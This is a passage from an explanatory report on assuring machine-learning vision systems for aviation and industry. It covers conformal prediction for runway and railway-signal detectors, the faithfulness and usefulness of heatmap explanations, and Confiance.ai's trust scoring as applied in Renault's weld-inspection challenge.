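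Coverage also varies between images. If the sun shines into the lens on 1% of approaches and the detector fails on every one of them, a 90% guarantee can still hold. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) uses two classical inequalities to limit the share of images with a high miss rate. By Markov's inequality, an average miss rate of 10% means that at most 20% of images can have a miss rate of 50% or more. Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter limit if the standard deviation of the miss rate is known. If it is 5 points, at most 1.5% of images can have a miss rate that high, which is still a lot for landing aircraft.

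Ideally, the 90% would hold for every image separately. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that several statisticians showed this is impossible without further assumptions about the data, at least for methods that give usefully small answers. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for groups of images, such as those with glare or a wet runway, so that each group has its own margin and its own 90%. But each group needs its own calibration images, and the rarest conditions are the hardest to photograph. Engineers must also think of each group in advance, and the operational design domain has the same weakness.

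### Why 10⁻⁹ needs a billion images

The algorithm breaks down if the error rate is too low for the number of images. With 99 images and α = 0.5%, step 3 asks for the 100th smallest of 99 scores. The only safe answer is then an unlimited margin, or a box as large as the picture, which certainly contains the runway but is useless. A useful guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration images:

| Error rate per image | Calibration images needed |
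|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 999,999,999 |

A billion images is about 9,000 times the size of LARD 2.0, the largest of the runway datasets described earlier. Engineers would also have to convert the per-flight-hour limit into an error rate per image.

The minimum numbers understate how many images are needed. With 9,999 images, the threshold for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is the largest score in the set, so one mislabelled image could set the margin for every aircraft. The chance that this margin achieves 1 in 10,000 is only about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 independent images, about as many as the manufacturer needed to test a finished camera against the same limit. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, but it does find a margin with which an imperfect detector can meet the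 requirement.

### Railway signals

On French secondary lines, drivers still read signals beside the track, and a camera could help them. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 3,414 images from 41 online videos filmed from trains, and marked 3,508 signals in them by hand. They applied conformal prediction to three existing detectors, using 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing, with a target error rate of 10%.

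Video frames are a problem for exchangeability, because neighbouring frames show the same signal and usually produce similar errors. Andéol, Fel and colleagues left at least five seconds between frames to reduce this similarity. But frames from one journey still share a railway line, a camera and often the weather, so dividing them between calibration and testing can make the coverage look better than it is.

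A stricter approach is to treat each journey or flight as a single calibration case, scored by the largest margin that any of its frames needed. With 99 journeys and the usual threshold, there would be a 90% chance that the margin is large enough for every frame of the next journey. This is closer to what a railway needs, but it makes the boxes larger and requires more data, because a whole journey supplies only one calibration case. With the 41 videos, the method could not guarantee an error rate below 1 in 42.

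The researchers compared two kinds of margin. An additive margin is a fixed number of pixels. Adding 10 pixels to each side doubles the width of a 20-pixel box around a distant signal but widens a 200-pixel box by only a tenth. A multiplicative margin is a fixed proportion of the box's width and height, which suits distant signals better but can add a lot to the boxes around nearby ones.

They also compared two ways of covering all four sides. The older method, called a Bonferroni correction, calculates a separate threshold for each side with an error rate of α/4, so that the combined error rate stays within α. It is safe but usually gives larger boxes than necessary, and it needs four times as many calibration images for a given α. The other method uses the single score described above, the largest error on any side. For the detector DiffusionDet with additive margins, switching to the single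 score reduced coverage from 96% to 92%, closer to the 90% target. The average "stretch", roughly the factor by which each side of the box grows, fell from 1.88 to 1.53.

Another detector, DETR, covered 98 to 99% of its detected signals even with the single score. That is well above the coverage the theorem suggests for a large, exchangeable calibration set, and the Bonferroni correction cannot explain the difference.

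All these figures leave out signals that the detector missed completely, though these would matter more to a train driver than the ones it found. YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins, with an average stretch as low as 1.33, partly because it found few signals and drew accurate boxes around those.

### Conformal risk control

To count missed signals, Andéol and colleagues turned to conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other measures of error. The engineer chooses a loss, such as the proportion of signals in an image that the boxes fail to contain. It must have a maximum value B, and it must never increase when the boxes get larger. The method takes the smallest margin λ for which

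n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration images. The second term allows for the new image having the worst possible loss. With 99 images, B = 1 and α = 10%, the average calibration loss must be at most 9.1%. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the method gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction.

The choice of loss made an enormous difference to the boxes. These are the results for DiffusionDet, without any extra training on railway images:

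| Requirement | Average stretch |
|---|---|
| In 90% of images, contain at least three-quarters of the signals | 9.7 to 9.8 |
| Contain 90% of an image's signals on average | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Cover 90% of the signals' area on average | about 1.6 |

Under the strictest requirement, the box around a signal 40 pixels wide grows to nearly 400 pixels, in an image 1,280 pixels wide. One distant missed signal can cause this, because the margin has to grow until a box drawn around something else reaches it. Requiring boxes to cover only most of a signal's area keeps them small, but the part left outside might contain the red lamp.

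For the other two detectors, no margin brought the average loss down to 10% until the researchers trained them further on railway images. Before that, the detectors drew no box in too many pictures, so there was nothing to enlarge. Even after the further training, one detector had an average loss of 12% on the test images, perhaps by chance. Andéol and colleagues concluded that conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reduce risk enough for certified systems.

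A detector also has a confidence threshold, below which it discards boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) includes this threshold in the guarantee. The method first lowers the threshold until enough boxes remain, then calculates the margin and a list of possible classes for each object, such as "boat or plane". A single limit covers the errors in location and class combined. The threshold is set first because the margin depends on which boxes remain. Ordinary conformal risk control can't handle both steps because it can adjust only one parameter.

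They tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. For DETR with a total error rate of 10%, the best settings gave a stretch of 1.06 when boxes could miss part of an object and about 1.6 when they had to contain all of it. Class lists averaged barely more than one entry, but the detector had to keep 19 to 26 boxes per image. The guarantee doesn't limit false detections, so a detector could meet it while also marking a motorway as a runway. Poor choices elsewhere in the method gave useless results, including a stretch of 29 and lists of 47 classes.

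### Runways and changing conditions

Runways are an easier test because each LARD image contains only one. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues used PUNCC with two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. The next stage of the landing system crops the image to the detector's box and looks for the runway's corners. It becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible and loses precision if the crop is too large.

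The original detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which only requires a good overlap between the box and the runway. When the box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%, because the boxes were nearly right but almost always cut off an edge of the runway.

With an error rate of 30%, the conformal margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the stretch was only 1.11 to 1.16. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77% of cases, and the stricter score rose sharply, to between 53 and 57%. But about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, so the experiment demonstrates the technique at an error rate far too high for a landing.

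At most about 4% of the 2,315 test images are real, because LARD contains only 103 frames from real landings. The detector could therefore fail on every real frame and still reach 75% coverage on the test set. According to the paper, the guarantee depends on calibration conditions matching those in use.

Conditions will also change once the camera is in service. If engineers know how they have changed, they can give more weight to calibration images of conditions that have become more common. Suppose glare appears in 10 of 1,000 calibration images but on 20% of an airline's approaches. Each glare image then gets a weight of 20, and each of the others about 0.8. This reduces precision, because the weighted set is worth only about 215 equally weighted images and still contains only ten pictures of glare. Weighting also cannot account for snow if the calibration set has no pictures of it.

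Adaptive methods don't require anyone to know what has changed. They adjust the error rate used in the algorithm after each observed result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last box missed part of the runway and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which enlarges later boxes. Each success raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. One miss therefore offsets nine successes, and the long-run error rate stays near 10%.

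This suits a factory where an inspector checks the results. An aircraft would need another source for the runway's true position after each image. The boxes would grow only after a miss, which may be too late. The margins would also keep changing in service, whereas the draft aviation standard assumes that learning stops before the system enters service.

### What authorities accept

No authority appears to have accepted a conformal guarantee as sufficient evidence for a safety-critical function. Measured coverage on independent flights could contribute to the evidence EASA wants on generalisation. It would not replace the work on data quality, because a guarantee calibrated on unrepresentative images holds only for similar images.

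DEEL's certification workgroup planned to use conformal prediction alongside other evidence. Pagetti describes an effort to combine statistical guarantees with the usual safety calculations, and says the workgroup's practical studies led to contributions to the joint aviation committee WG-114/G-34. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods for machine learning, which found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

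Conformal prediction might also help determine when a camera system should give no answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, includes it among methods that discard outputs that are too uncertain. A fixed margin cannot do this because it enlarges every box by the same amount, however difficult the image. The score has to take account of a separate estimate of uncertainty, so that doubtful boxes grow more. The system could then hide any box that grows too large and leave the pilots to find the runway themselves. Engineers would have to recalibrate on the remaining boxes, since the original 90% guarantee applied to all of them, and then show how often the display goes blank during a landing.

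## Do explanations of a model count as evidence?

Tests and conformal margins can establish how often a runway detector fails, but not why it succeeds. Engineers use explanation methods to check whether it relies on the wrong clues, such as approach lights. Most are attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. For images, engineers usually draw these scores as a heatmap.

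### Who needs an explanation?

EASA's 2024 concept paper asks for the following:

| Audience | Question | What the manufacturer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model rely on the wrong features? | Documented methods that help link inputs to outputs and detect remaining bias |
| Certifier | Does the model do anything nobody intended? | The same methods, chosen to suit the certifier's expertise |
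| Pilot | Should I trust this box now? | Clear, relevant information at the right time, and warnings of unsafe conditions |
| Accident investigator | What did the system receive, and what did it do? | A time-ordered record of inputs and outputs, in memory that survives a crash |

EASA does not prescribe an explanation method. It mentions heatmaps only as an illustration and expects better techniques to emerge. It also says that explanations are impractical without confidence in the model's performance, so they can add to the test evidence but cannot replace it.

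Heatmaps are of little use to pilots, who have no time to study one 17 seconds from touchdown. EASA accepts that a real-time explanation may bring no benefit when time is short. For simple aids such as improved traffic displays, it asks only that they meet the existing rules on cockpit design. A box around the runway would probably count as a simple aid.

Investigators mainly need the recording. The model's weights stay frozen in service, so investigators can rerun the same model on the recorded images and apply any explanation method. Developers and certifiers are therefore the main users of heatmaps.

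### From gradients to Sobol indices

The simplest gradient method calculates ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, which is how quickly the network's score S for an answer changes when that pixel changes slightly. The whole calculation takes a few hundredths of a second. But if the network is almost certain, small changes even to pixels that matter may barely affect the score. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map.

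Perturbation methods change the image and measure how the model's output changes. Occlusion, for example, covers one region at a time with a grey square and records how far the score falls. It needs no access to the network's internals, so a certifier could use it on a supplier's closed component.

Occlusion misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a detector scores 1 if either the stripes at the start of the runway or the lines along its edges are visible, and 0 if neither is. Covering only one of them leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns both zero importance.

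Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, solved this for DEEL with a technique from physics and economics. They change many regions at random and work out how much of the variation in the score comes from each one. Write f for the score and Mᵢ for the random mask over region i. Each region gets two numbers, its first-order index and its total index:

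Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Mᵢ]) / Var(f)

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index measures the region's effect on its own, and the total index adds its interactions with other regions. If each feature in the example is covered at random half the time, the score is 1 in three cases out of four, so its variance is 3/16. The average score is 1 with the stripes visible and 1/2 with them covered. These two averages have a variance of 1/16, and dividing that by 3/16 gives the stripes a first-order index of 1/3.

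The total index of the stripes measures how much the score varies when the edge lines are held fixed. If the edge lines are visible, the stripes make no difference and the variance is 0. If the edge lines are covered, the stripes switch the score between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. The average of the two is 1/8, and dividing it by the score's overall variance gives a total index of 2/3. The edge lines have the same total index.

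Fel and colleagues divide each real image into an 11 × 11 grid and fade the squares towards grey by random amounts. This takes 3,936 runs of the network (32 × (121 + 2)), about half as many as RISE, an earlier random-masking method. An explanation took about 6 seconds, compared with 13 for RISE.

DEEL distributes these methods in its free Xplique library. *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes a first version with more than 14 attribution methods, written by researchers from ANITI, IRT Saint Exupéry, the railway company SNCF and others. Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), says the library implements methods from more than 50 papers. According to the library's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Xplique*, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Sobol method work on object detectors, but Grad-CAM does not. A newer module explains an output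 by retrieving similar examples from a dataset. DEEL still maintains the library, and piwheels' *Xplique* lists three releases in February 2026.

### Scoring a heatmap

Two explanation methods often give different maps for the same image, and nobody has the correct map to compare them with. Researchers therefore test whether a map is faithful, meaning that the regions it highlights affect the model's output.

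The deletion test removes regions in order of their importance on the map and measures the area under the curve of the score. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly, so a small area is good. Divide a runway picture into four regions and suppose the detector's score starts at 0.90:

| Regions removed | Map A: stripes, edge lines, grass, sky | Map B: sky, grass, stripes, edge lines |
|---|---|---|
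| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area is 0.28 for map A and 0.61 for map B, so map A scores better. The insertion test reverses this by starting with a blank image and adding the most important regions first, so a larger area is better.

Fel and colleagues ran the deletion test, in which lower scores are better, on 2,000 photographs. On ResNet50V2, a common network, the Sobol method scored 0.121, Integrated Gradients 0.123 and RISE 0.127. Removing pixels at random scored 0.235, and Occlusion did worse, at 0.350. On the other three networks, Integrated Gradients beat the Sobol method.

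Deletion tests the detector on images that no camera would produce, such as a runway with a grey rectangle over its stripes. The score in the example might fall from 0.90 to 0.40 because the detector relies on the stripes, or because the rectangle itself interferes with detection. Insertion has the same problem, since its first images are almost entirely grey. The choice of grey also matters, because a method that uses grey squares to make its map has an advantage in a test that also uses them.

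One remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on the altered images after each removal so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. This creates a new difficulty for certification, because the retrained network is not the one that will be used in flight.

Xplique also includes a fidelity correlation, which removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the score falls furthest for the groups the map rates highest. Another measure, stability, tests how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. High stability alone proves little, since a method that drew the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

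### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found methods with a similar defect. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change completely.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was gone.

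In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which could easily have convinced an inspector that the network had learned to recognise digits.

Later work disputes how much this proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. This is a fair objection to banning a method outright, but it also means that a method's success on one task is little evidence of how it will perform on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to detectors, so a manufacturer could run them on its own runway camera before showing anyone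 a heatmap.

### Do heatmaps help people?

A faithful heatmap is still useless if its reader learns nothing about the model from it. As part of the DEEL project, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people recruited online to predict a model's answers. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most also saw a heatmap for each image. They then had to predict the model's answers, right or wrong, for seven new images without heatmaps. Each person did this three times.

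There were three tasks. In the first, the researchers deliberately recreated the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to distinguish. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox. The scores below give participants' accuracy relative to people who saw no heatmaps, who score 1:

| Task | Range for the six methods | Best method | Methods significantly better than no heatmap |
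|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | Grad-CAM | 3 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | 3 |
| Foxes | 0.90 to 1.00 | None | 0 |

In the last test on the first task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. The plain gradient tied for best on the leaf task but tied for worst on the husky task. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, helped significantly on both tasks.

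Some participants saw maps that had nothing to do with the model. They did slightly worse than people without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the third. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these mixed results support that only weakly.

Deletion scores did not predict which methods helped, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. A manufacturer could therefore report an excellent deletion score for heatmaps from which an inspector learns nothing.

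*AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a 2024 Confiance.ai review by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, also separates faithfulness from usefulness, but it suggests assessing usefulness by asking people whether an explanation would help them. Colin and colleagues' approach is safer, because people may like an explanation that misleads them. However, the participants in Colin and colleagues' study were members of the public, and engineers who know the model might do better or worse.

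### From "where" to "what"

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A bright patch on a fox's ear could be highlighting its shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. They compared the regions highlighted for the two classes and found that heatmaps helped less when those regions looked more alike. Their account is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks.

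Concept-based methods try to show what features a network is responding to. In an older version, an engineer collects images with and without a feature, such as approach lights. The software finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups, then tests how much that direction affects the output. This approach only works for features that someone has thought of.

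The DEEL team's answer, CRAFT, finds the concepts itself:

1. It cuts images of one class into small crops and runs them through the first part of the network.
2. It looks for a few patterns of activation that can be added together, in different amounts, to approximate the activations of every crop. Each pattern is a concept.
3. It varies the amount of each concept and uses Sobol indices to measure the effect on the network's final answer.
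4. It displays the ten crops that best represent each concept.

For a runway detector, one concept might appear as ten crops of painted stripes and another as ten crops of approach lights. If the lights had the higher index, the developers would have found a dependence they had not thought to test for. But a person still has to decide what the crops have in common. If every crop shows lights in grass, the concept could be the lights or the grass. Colin and colleagues also cite an experiment from before CRAFT in which concept-based explanations did not help people identify the features that biased a model.

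### Finding faults and ruling them out

Developers can test what a suspicious heatmap suggests. If it highlights the approach lights, they can erase the lights from the test images, or photograph runways without lights, and count how many runways the model misses. An authority can check that count without trusting the heatmap. This use of heatmaps fits two of the purposes EASA lists for explanations: strengthening the link between input and output, and detecting remaining bias.

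EASA's third purpose is to help show the absence of unintended behaviour, and the evidence here is much weaker. Awadid and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's biases and create unwarranted trust. Even a faithful explanation usually covers only a single image.

Suppose a detector relies on the background in 1% of images, and an inspector examines 300 heatmaps from independent images. If every affected map made the fault obvious, the inspector would have a 5% chance of missing it altogether. If half of the affected maps showed the fault, and the inspector recognised it in half of those, the chance would rise to 47%.

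Nobody knows these detection rates in advance for a new detector. Developers could estimate them by deliberately training a copy with a known fault, as Colin and colleagues did with the huskies, and counting how often inspectors find it. The result would apply only to faults similar to the one they planted.

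## How did Confiance.ai measure trust, and what happened in factories?

A manufacturer that tests a model's robustness, checks its stated confidence and studies its heatmaps gets results in different units. Someone still has to decide whether the model is good enough, or which of two models is better. Confiance.ai developed a way to combine such results into one score. In 2025 its successors held a public competition based on this method, using photographs of welds from Renault's production lines.

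### From attributes to a score

Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, set out the method. They define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", a phrase from a draft international standard. They concede that nobody can measure this in the strict sense, because there is no physical quantity to compare with a reference. Engineers can, however, divide it into trust attributes, such as robustness, and put each one on a scale. The method has four steps:

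1. Draw a tree with overall trust at the root and attributes specific enough to test at the tips. For a weld camera, robustness might branch into blur, lighting and rotation.
2. Choose a metric for each tip.
3. Convert every result to a scale from 0 (the property is absent) to 1 (the stakeholder is fully satisfied). A response time of 80 milliseconds might be worth 1 on one production line and 0 on a faster one.
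4. Combine the converted results, giving more weight to the attributes that matter more to the stakeholder.

This is a form of multi-criteria analysis, which people also use to choose between, say, building sites that differ in price, noise and access.

Some metrics are simple, such as data completeness, which is the share of entries that are not missing. In Renault's larger weld dataset, 90% of the pictures come with a box marking the weld, so that field has a completeness of 0.9. Explainability has no agreed scale, and people have to judge the explanations. Awadid and colleagues group the attributes under six headings: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. They add that engineers can assess the attributes only if the operational design domain (ODD) is clear, and that many AI prototypes leave it vague.

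The scoring is one part of an "end-to-end" method that follows a component from its specification to its use. The programme spent its first year surveying existing tools and its later years on industrial cases, new software and guidelines, according to its white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024). This work produced the more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools that the European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains. IRT SystemX sorts the software into nine sets, including data management, component evaluation, robustness and uncertainty.

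### The weld challenge

The Welding Quality Detection Challenge asked outsiders to improve on the weld-inspection network that Renault's quality managers would not rely on. According to IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025), SystemX organised it with Renault's support, and the body that became the association sponsored it. First prize was €4,000.

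Participants received 22,851 photographs of three types of weld seam, only 500 of which showed a defect. For each new photograph, their component had to answer "good", "defective" or "unknown". It could also supply probabilities and a score for whether the photograph was out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained and tested. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives the six attributes and their weights:

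| Attribute | Weight | What the organisers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost of errors, accuracy and speed on ordinary photographs |
| Robustness | 0.25 | Accuracy as blur, lighting changes, rotation and shift increase |
| OOD monitoring | 0.20 | Whether the component notices that a photograph doesn't show the weld clearly |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Whether its probabilities are accurate and help to reduce costs |
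| Generalisation | 0.05 | Results on similar types of weld that were not in the training data |
| Drift | 0.05 | Costs and OOD detection as the pictures gradually get worse |

The costs of each answer are very uneven:

| | Answer "good" | Answer "defective" | Answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is good | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |
| Weld is defective | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |

Suppose the model thinks a weld has a probability p of being defective. The expected cost of each answer is then:

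"Good": 0.4(1 − p) + 3,000p = 0.4 + 2,999.6p

"Defective": 30(1 − p) + 26.4p = 30 − 3.6p

"Unknown": 20(1 − p) + 41p = 20 + 21p

"Good" is cheaper than "unknown" only if 2,978.6p is less than 19.6, so p must be below about 0.66%. "Defective" is cheaper than "unknown" only if 24.6p is more than 10, so p must be above about 41%. Between those limits, the model should output "unknown" and leave the weld to an operator.

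About 2.2% of the photographs show a defect, which is over three times the highest risk at which a weld should be passed. A component that called every weld good would be right 97.8% of the time but would cost about 66 per weld, compared with about 20.5 for one that always answered "unknown".

The organisers also weight the seams, at 0.4 for two and 0.2 for the third, but the published formula doesn't make clear which costs the weight multiplies. If it multiplies every cost for a seam, the limits above stay the same. If it multiplies only the 3,000 for a missed defect, the 0.66% limit rises to 1.7% for the seams weighted 0.4 and 3.4% for the one weighted 0.2.

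### Problems with the scoring

On 13 June 2025 the organisers changed the main accuracy measure to the F1 score, which counts a missed defect and a false alarm equally, although the cost table lists them at 3,000 and 30. Under the published weights, F1 determines about 46% of the total score (18 points of performance, 25 of robustness and 3 of generalisation).

The organisers called the changes minor and said they had made them in response to feedback from the warm-up phase. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed them to adjust the formula only until the second phase, which was scheduled to begin on 14 April. Either the second phase started late or the organisers changed the formula two months after the deadline.

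The protocol is also inconsistent on calibration, which measures whether welds given a 10% chance of a defect turn out defective about 10% of the time. The text gives calibration errors on defective welds a weight of 0.8 and those on good welds 0.2, but the formula reverses the two. For a model whose probabilities are off by 0.30 on defective welds and 0.01 on good ones, the text's weights would multiply the uncertainty score by 0.52, and the formula's by 0.86. The formula therefore penalizes a model that is overconfident about defects much less than the text does.

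The robustness tests don't match the stated operating conditions either. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the competition's home page, says a weld may be rotated by up to 10° and shifted by about 100 pixels. The tests rotated pictures by up to 30° but shifted them by at most 20 pixels in each direction. A component could lose points for failing on rotations outside the stated range, and the tests didn't cover most of the permitted shifts.

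To test OOD monitoring, the organisers used pictures that a person would find clearly usable or clearly unusable, according to their *FAQ*. This avoids arguments about the right answer, but makes the test easier than monitoring in a factory, where some pictures are only somewhat dark. When one participant asked about such a picture, the organisers called it ambiguous.

Explainability is not one of the six attributes scored, although Renault wanted the system to show operators where a defect was and the home page listed explainability among the criteria. *How to build your AI component* says that the evaluation uses only a component's outputs, so any kind of model can compete, but a formal proof of robustness would earn no points.

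### Results

The European Trustworthy AI Association reports that the score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. Under the protocol, a "good" solution misclassifies 2.5 to 5% of welds, has a 5% error rate in out-of-distribution detection, and should score about 90. So 85 is a large improvement, but slightly below what the organisers considered good. If the 30 dates from before the June revision, which rescaled the scores, some of the rise could come from the rescaling.

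The rules required prizewinners to release their code, but no public description of the leading entries' methods seems to have appeared. CEA-List's *Awards and distinctions* (2025) says that the institute came third but does not explain how. The CEA was a founding member of Confiance.ai, but the rules barred only the organiser's own staff, their households and its contractors.

The best outside evidence comes from Chen and Zeng, in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images*, a 2026 conference paper from the engineering school CentraleSupélec. The school helped Confiance.ai to design a master's degree, so it is not a complete stranger to the programme. Chen and Zeng used the challenge's photographs and costs to train a common type of network in two ways. With ordinary training, it caught only half of the defects. When they gave defects extra weight in training, it caught 91%.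 They then compared several ways of turning the network's probabilities into answers:

| Rule for choosing the answer | Cost per weld, ordinary training | Cost per weld, extra weight on defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "good" or "defective" | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| Choose the lowest expected cost | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Say "unknown" when conformal prediction gives no single answer | 8.0 | 5.3 |

When the ordinary network had to classify every weld, it cost more than sending them all to a person. The lowest-cost rule, calculated above, greatly reduced that cost but made the better detector more expensive. Extra weight on defects had made that detector's probabilities less accurate, and at a threshold of 0.66%, small errors matter. Conformal prediction had the lowest costs in both columns, but this depends on human checks staying cheap. When Chen and Zeng made "unknown" ten times as expensive, its costs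 rose to 23.4 and 17.1, while combining it with the lowest-cost rule kept costs below 10.

Chen and Zeng's test set contained only 100 defective welds. Even if a component caught all of them, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3% of defective welds. They compared costs, detection rates and calibration rather than the six-attribute score, and nobody outside the programme appears to have tested whether components that score better on it also work better in a factory.

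### Can one number represent trust?

A weighted mean lets strength in one attribute hide failure in another. An entry with perfect marks for everything except OOD monitoring, where it gets zero, would score 80 and beat an entry with 79 for every attribute. If grease covered the camera lens, the first component might keep passing welds that were not visible in the image. Similarly, an entry could reach the reported 85 with perfect marks on five attributes and zero for uncertainty. The association's summary gives only the total, so readers cannot tell how the entry scored on each attribute.

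Mattioli and colleagues call it a "major limitation" that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent. They propose a Choquet integral instead, which can also weight combinations of attributes. Suppose performance and monitoring have a weight of 1 together but only 0.2 each alone. The score is then the lower of the two marks, plus 0.2 times the difference between them. An entry with marks of 1 and 0 gets 0.2, and one with 0.5 for both gets 0.5. An equal-weighted mean would give both entries 0.5. In 2023 this part of the method was still unfinished, and two years later the challenge used a weighted mean.

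The designers can also reply that the score is supposed to express one stakeholder's preferences. In the association's challenges, the industrial sponsor chooses the attributes and metrics, and another company could choose others. This is a reasonable defence of using the score to rank competitors, but not of using it to decide whether to install the winner, because the people who would ride in the car did not choose the weights.

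Minimum thresholds suit that decision better. The company would set one for each attribute and reject any component that fell below any of them, however well it did on the others. Aviation already works like this, since a developer cannot make up for a missed DO-178C objective by doing better on another. Renault's requirement is also a minimum threshold. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* states that a defective weld "must never be classified as OK".

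Floors have drawbacks too. Someone has to justify each one, and a component can fail by less than the measurement error. A test on 100 defects also cannot show that an error never happens, so the floor would have to be a rate. But a company could apply the floors first and use the weighted mean only to rank the components that pass.

### Trials in industry

The association says companies have applied and validated its methods on more than a dozen industrial cases. Most public information about the three best-known trials comes from the partners themselves, in IRT SystemX's 2024 announcement.

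Air Liquide counts its gas bottles with cameras, and rain, snow and darkness caused mistakes. Engineers used generative AI to remove water drops and snowflakes from the pictures and to turn night scenes into day, so they didn't have to retrain the counting model. The company reported fewer errors on night shifts and precision above 98%, but it didn't give the earlier precision or the number of pictures tested, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Altering the pictures might also erase a bottle or add one that isn't there. Such errors are a nuisance in an inventory, but using the technique in a critical system would require much stronger evidence.

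Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial photographs. Its engineers checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and used trust attributes and scores to evaluate and monitor performance. The announcement gives no numerical results and describes the work as "initial steps" towards industrial use.

The Renault trial went furthest, and was the first in which the partners evaluated the whole method. They concentrated on robustness, explanations and monitoring. After testing several weld-inspection models with its AIMOS tool, CEA-List reported that Renault was planning to integrate AIMOS into its quality control. No public report seems to confirm that Renault did so, or that the weld-inspection model went into regular use.

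Renault's human inspectors do not appear to have been replaced. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's description, still online in May 2026, an operator always performs the inspection because of the legal issues around user safety. The wording is almost identical to that of the 2025 challenge page, so it may not reflect every factory today. The proposed system would not replace the inspectors either, because it would send every photograph marked "defective" or "unknown" to an operator and save work only on the welds it passed. In IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems*, Renault describes AI as a virtual assistant that would reduce the mental load on operators.

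The foundation now offers a larger dataset, with about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of seam. At a defect rate of 1.4%, it should contain around 1,600 defective welds, more than three times as many as in the challenge. Experts provided some of the labels and operators provided others. The foundation says one reason to automate the inspection is that human error makes results inconsistent, so when a model disagrees with an operator's label, the model may be right.

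## What did Airbus's autonomous flights show?

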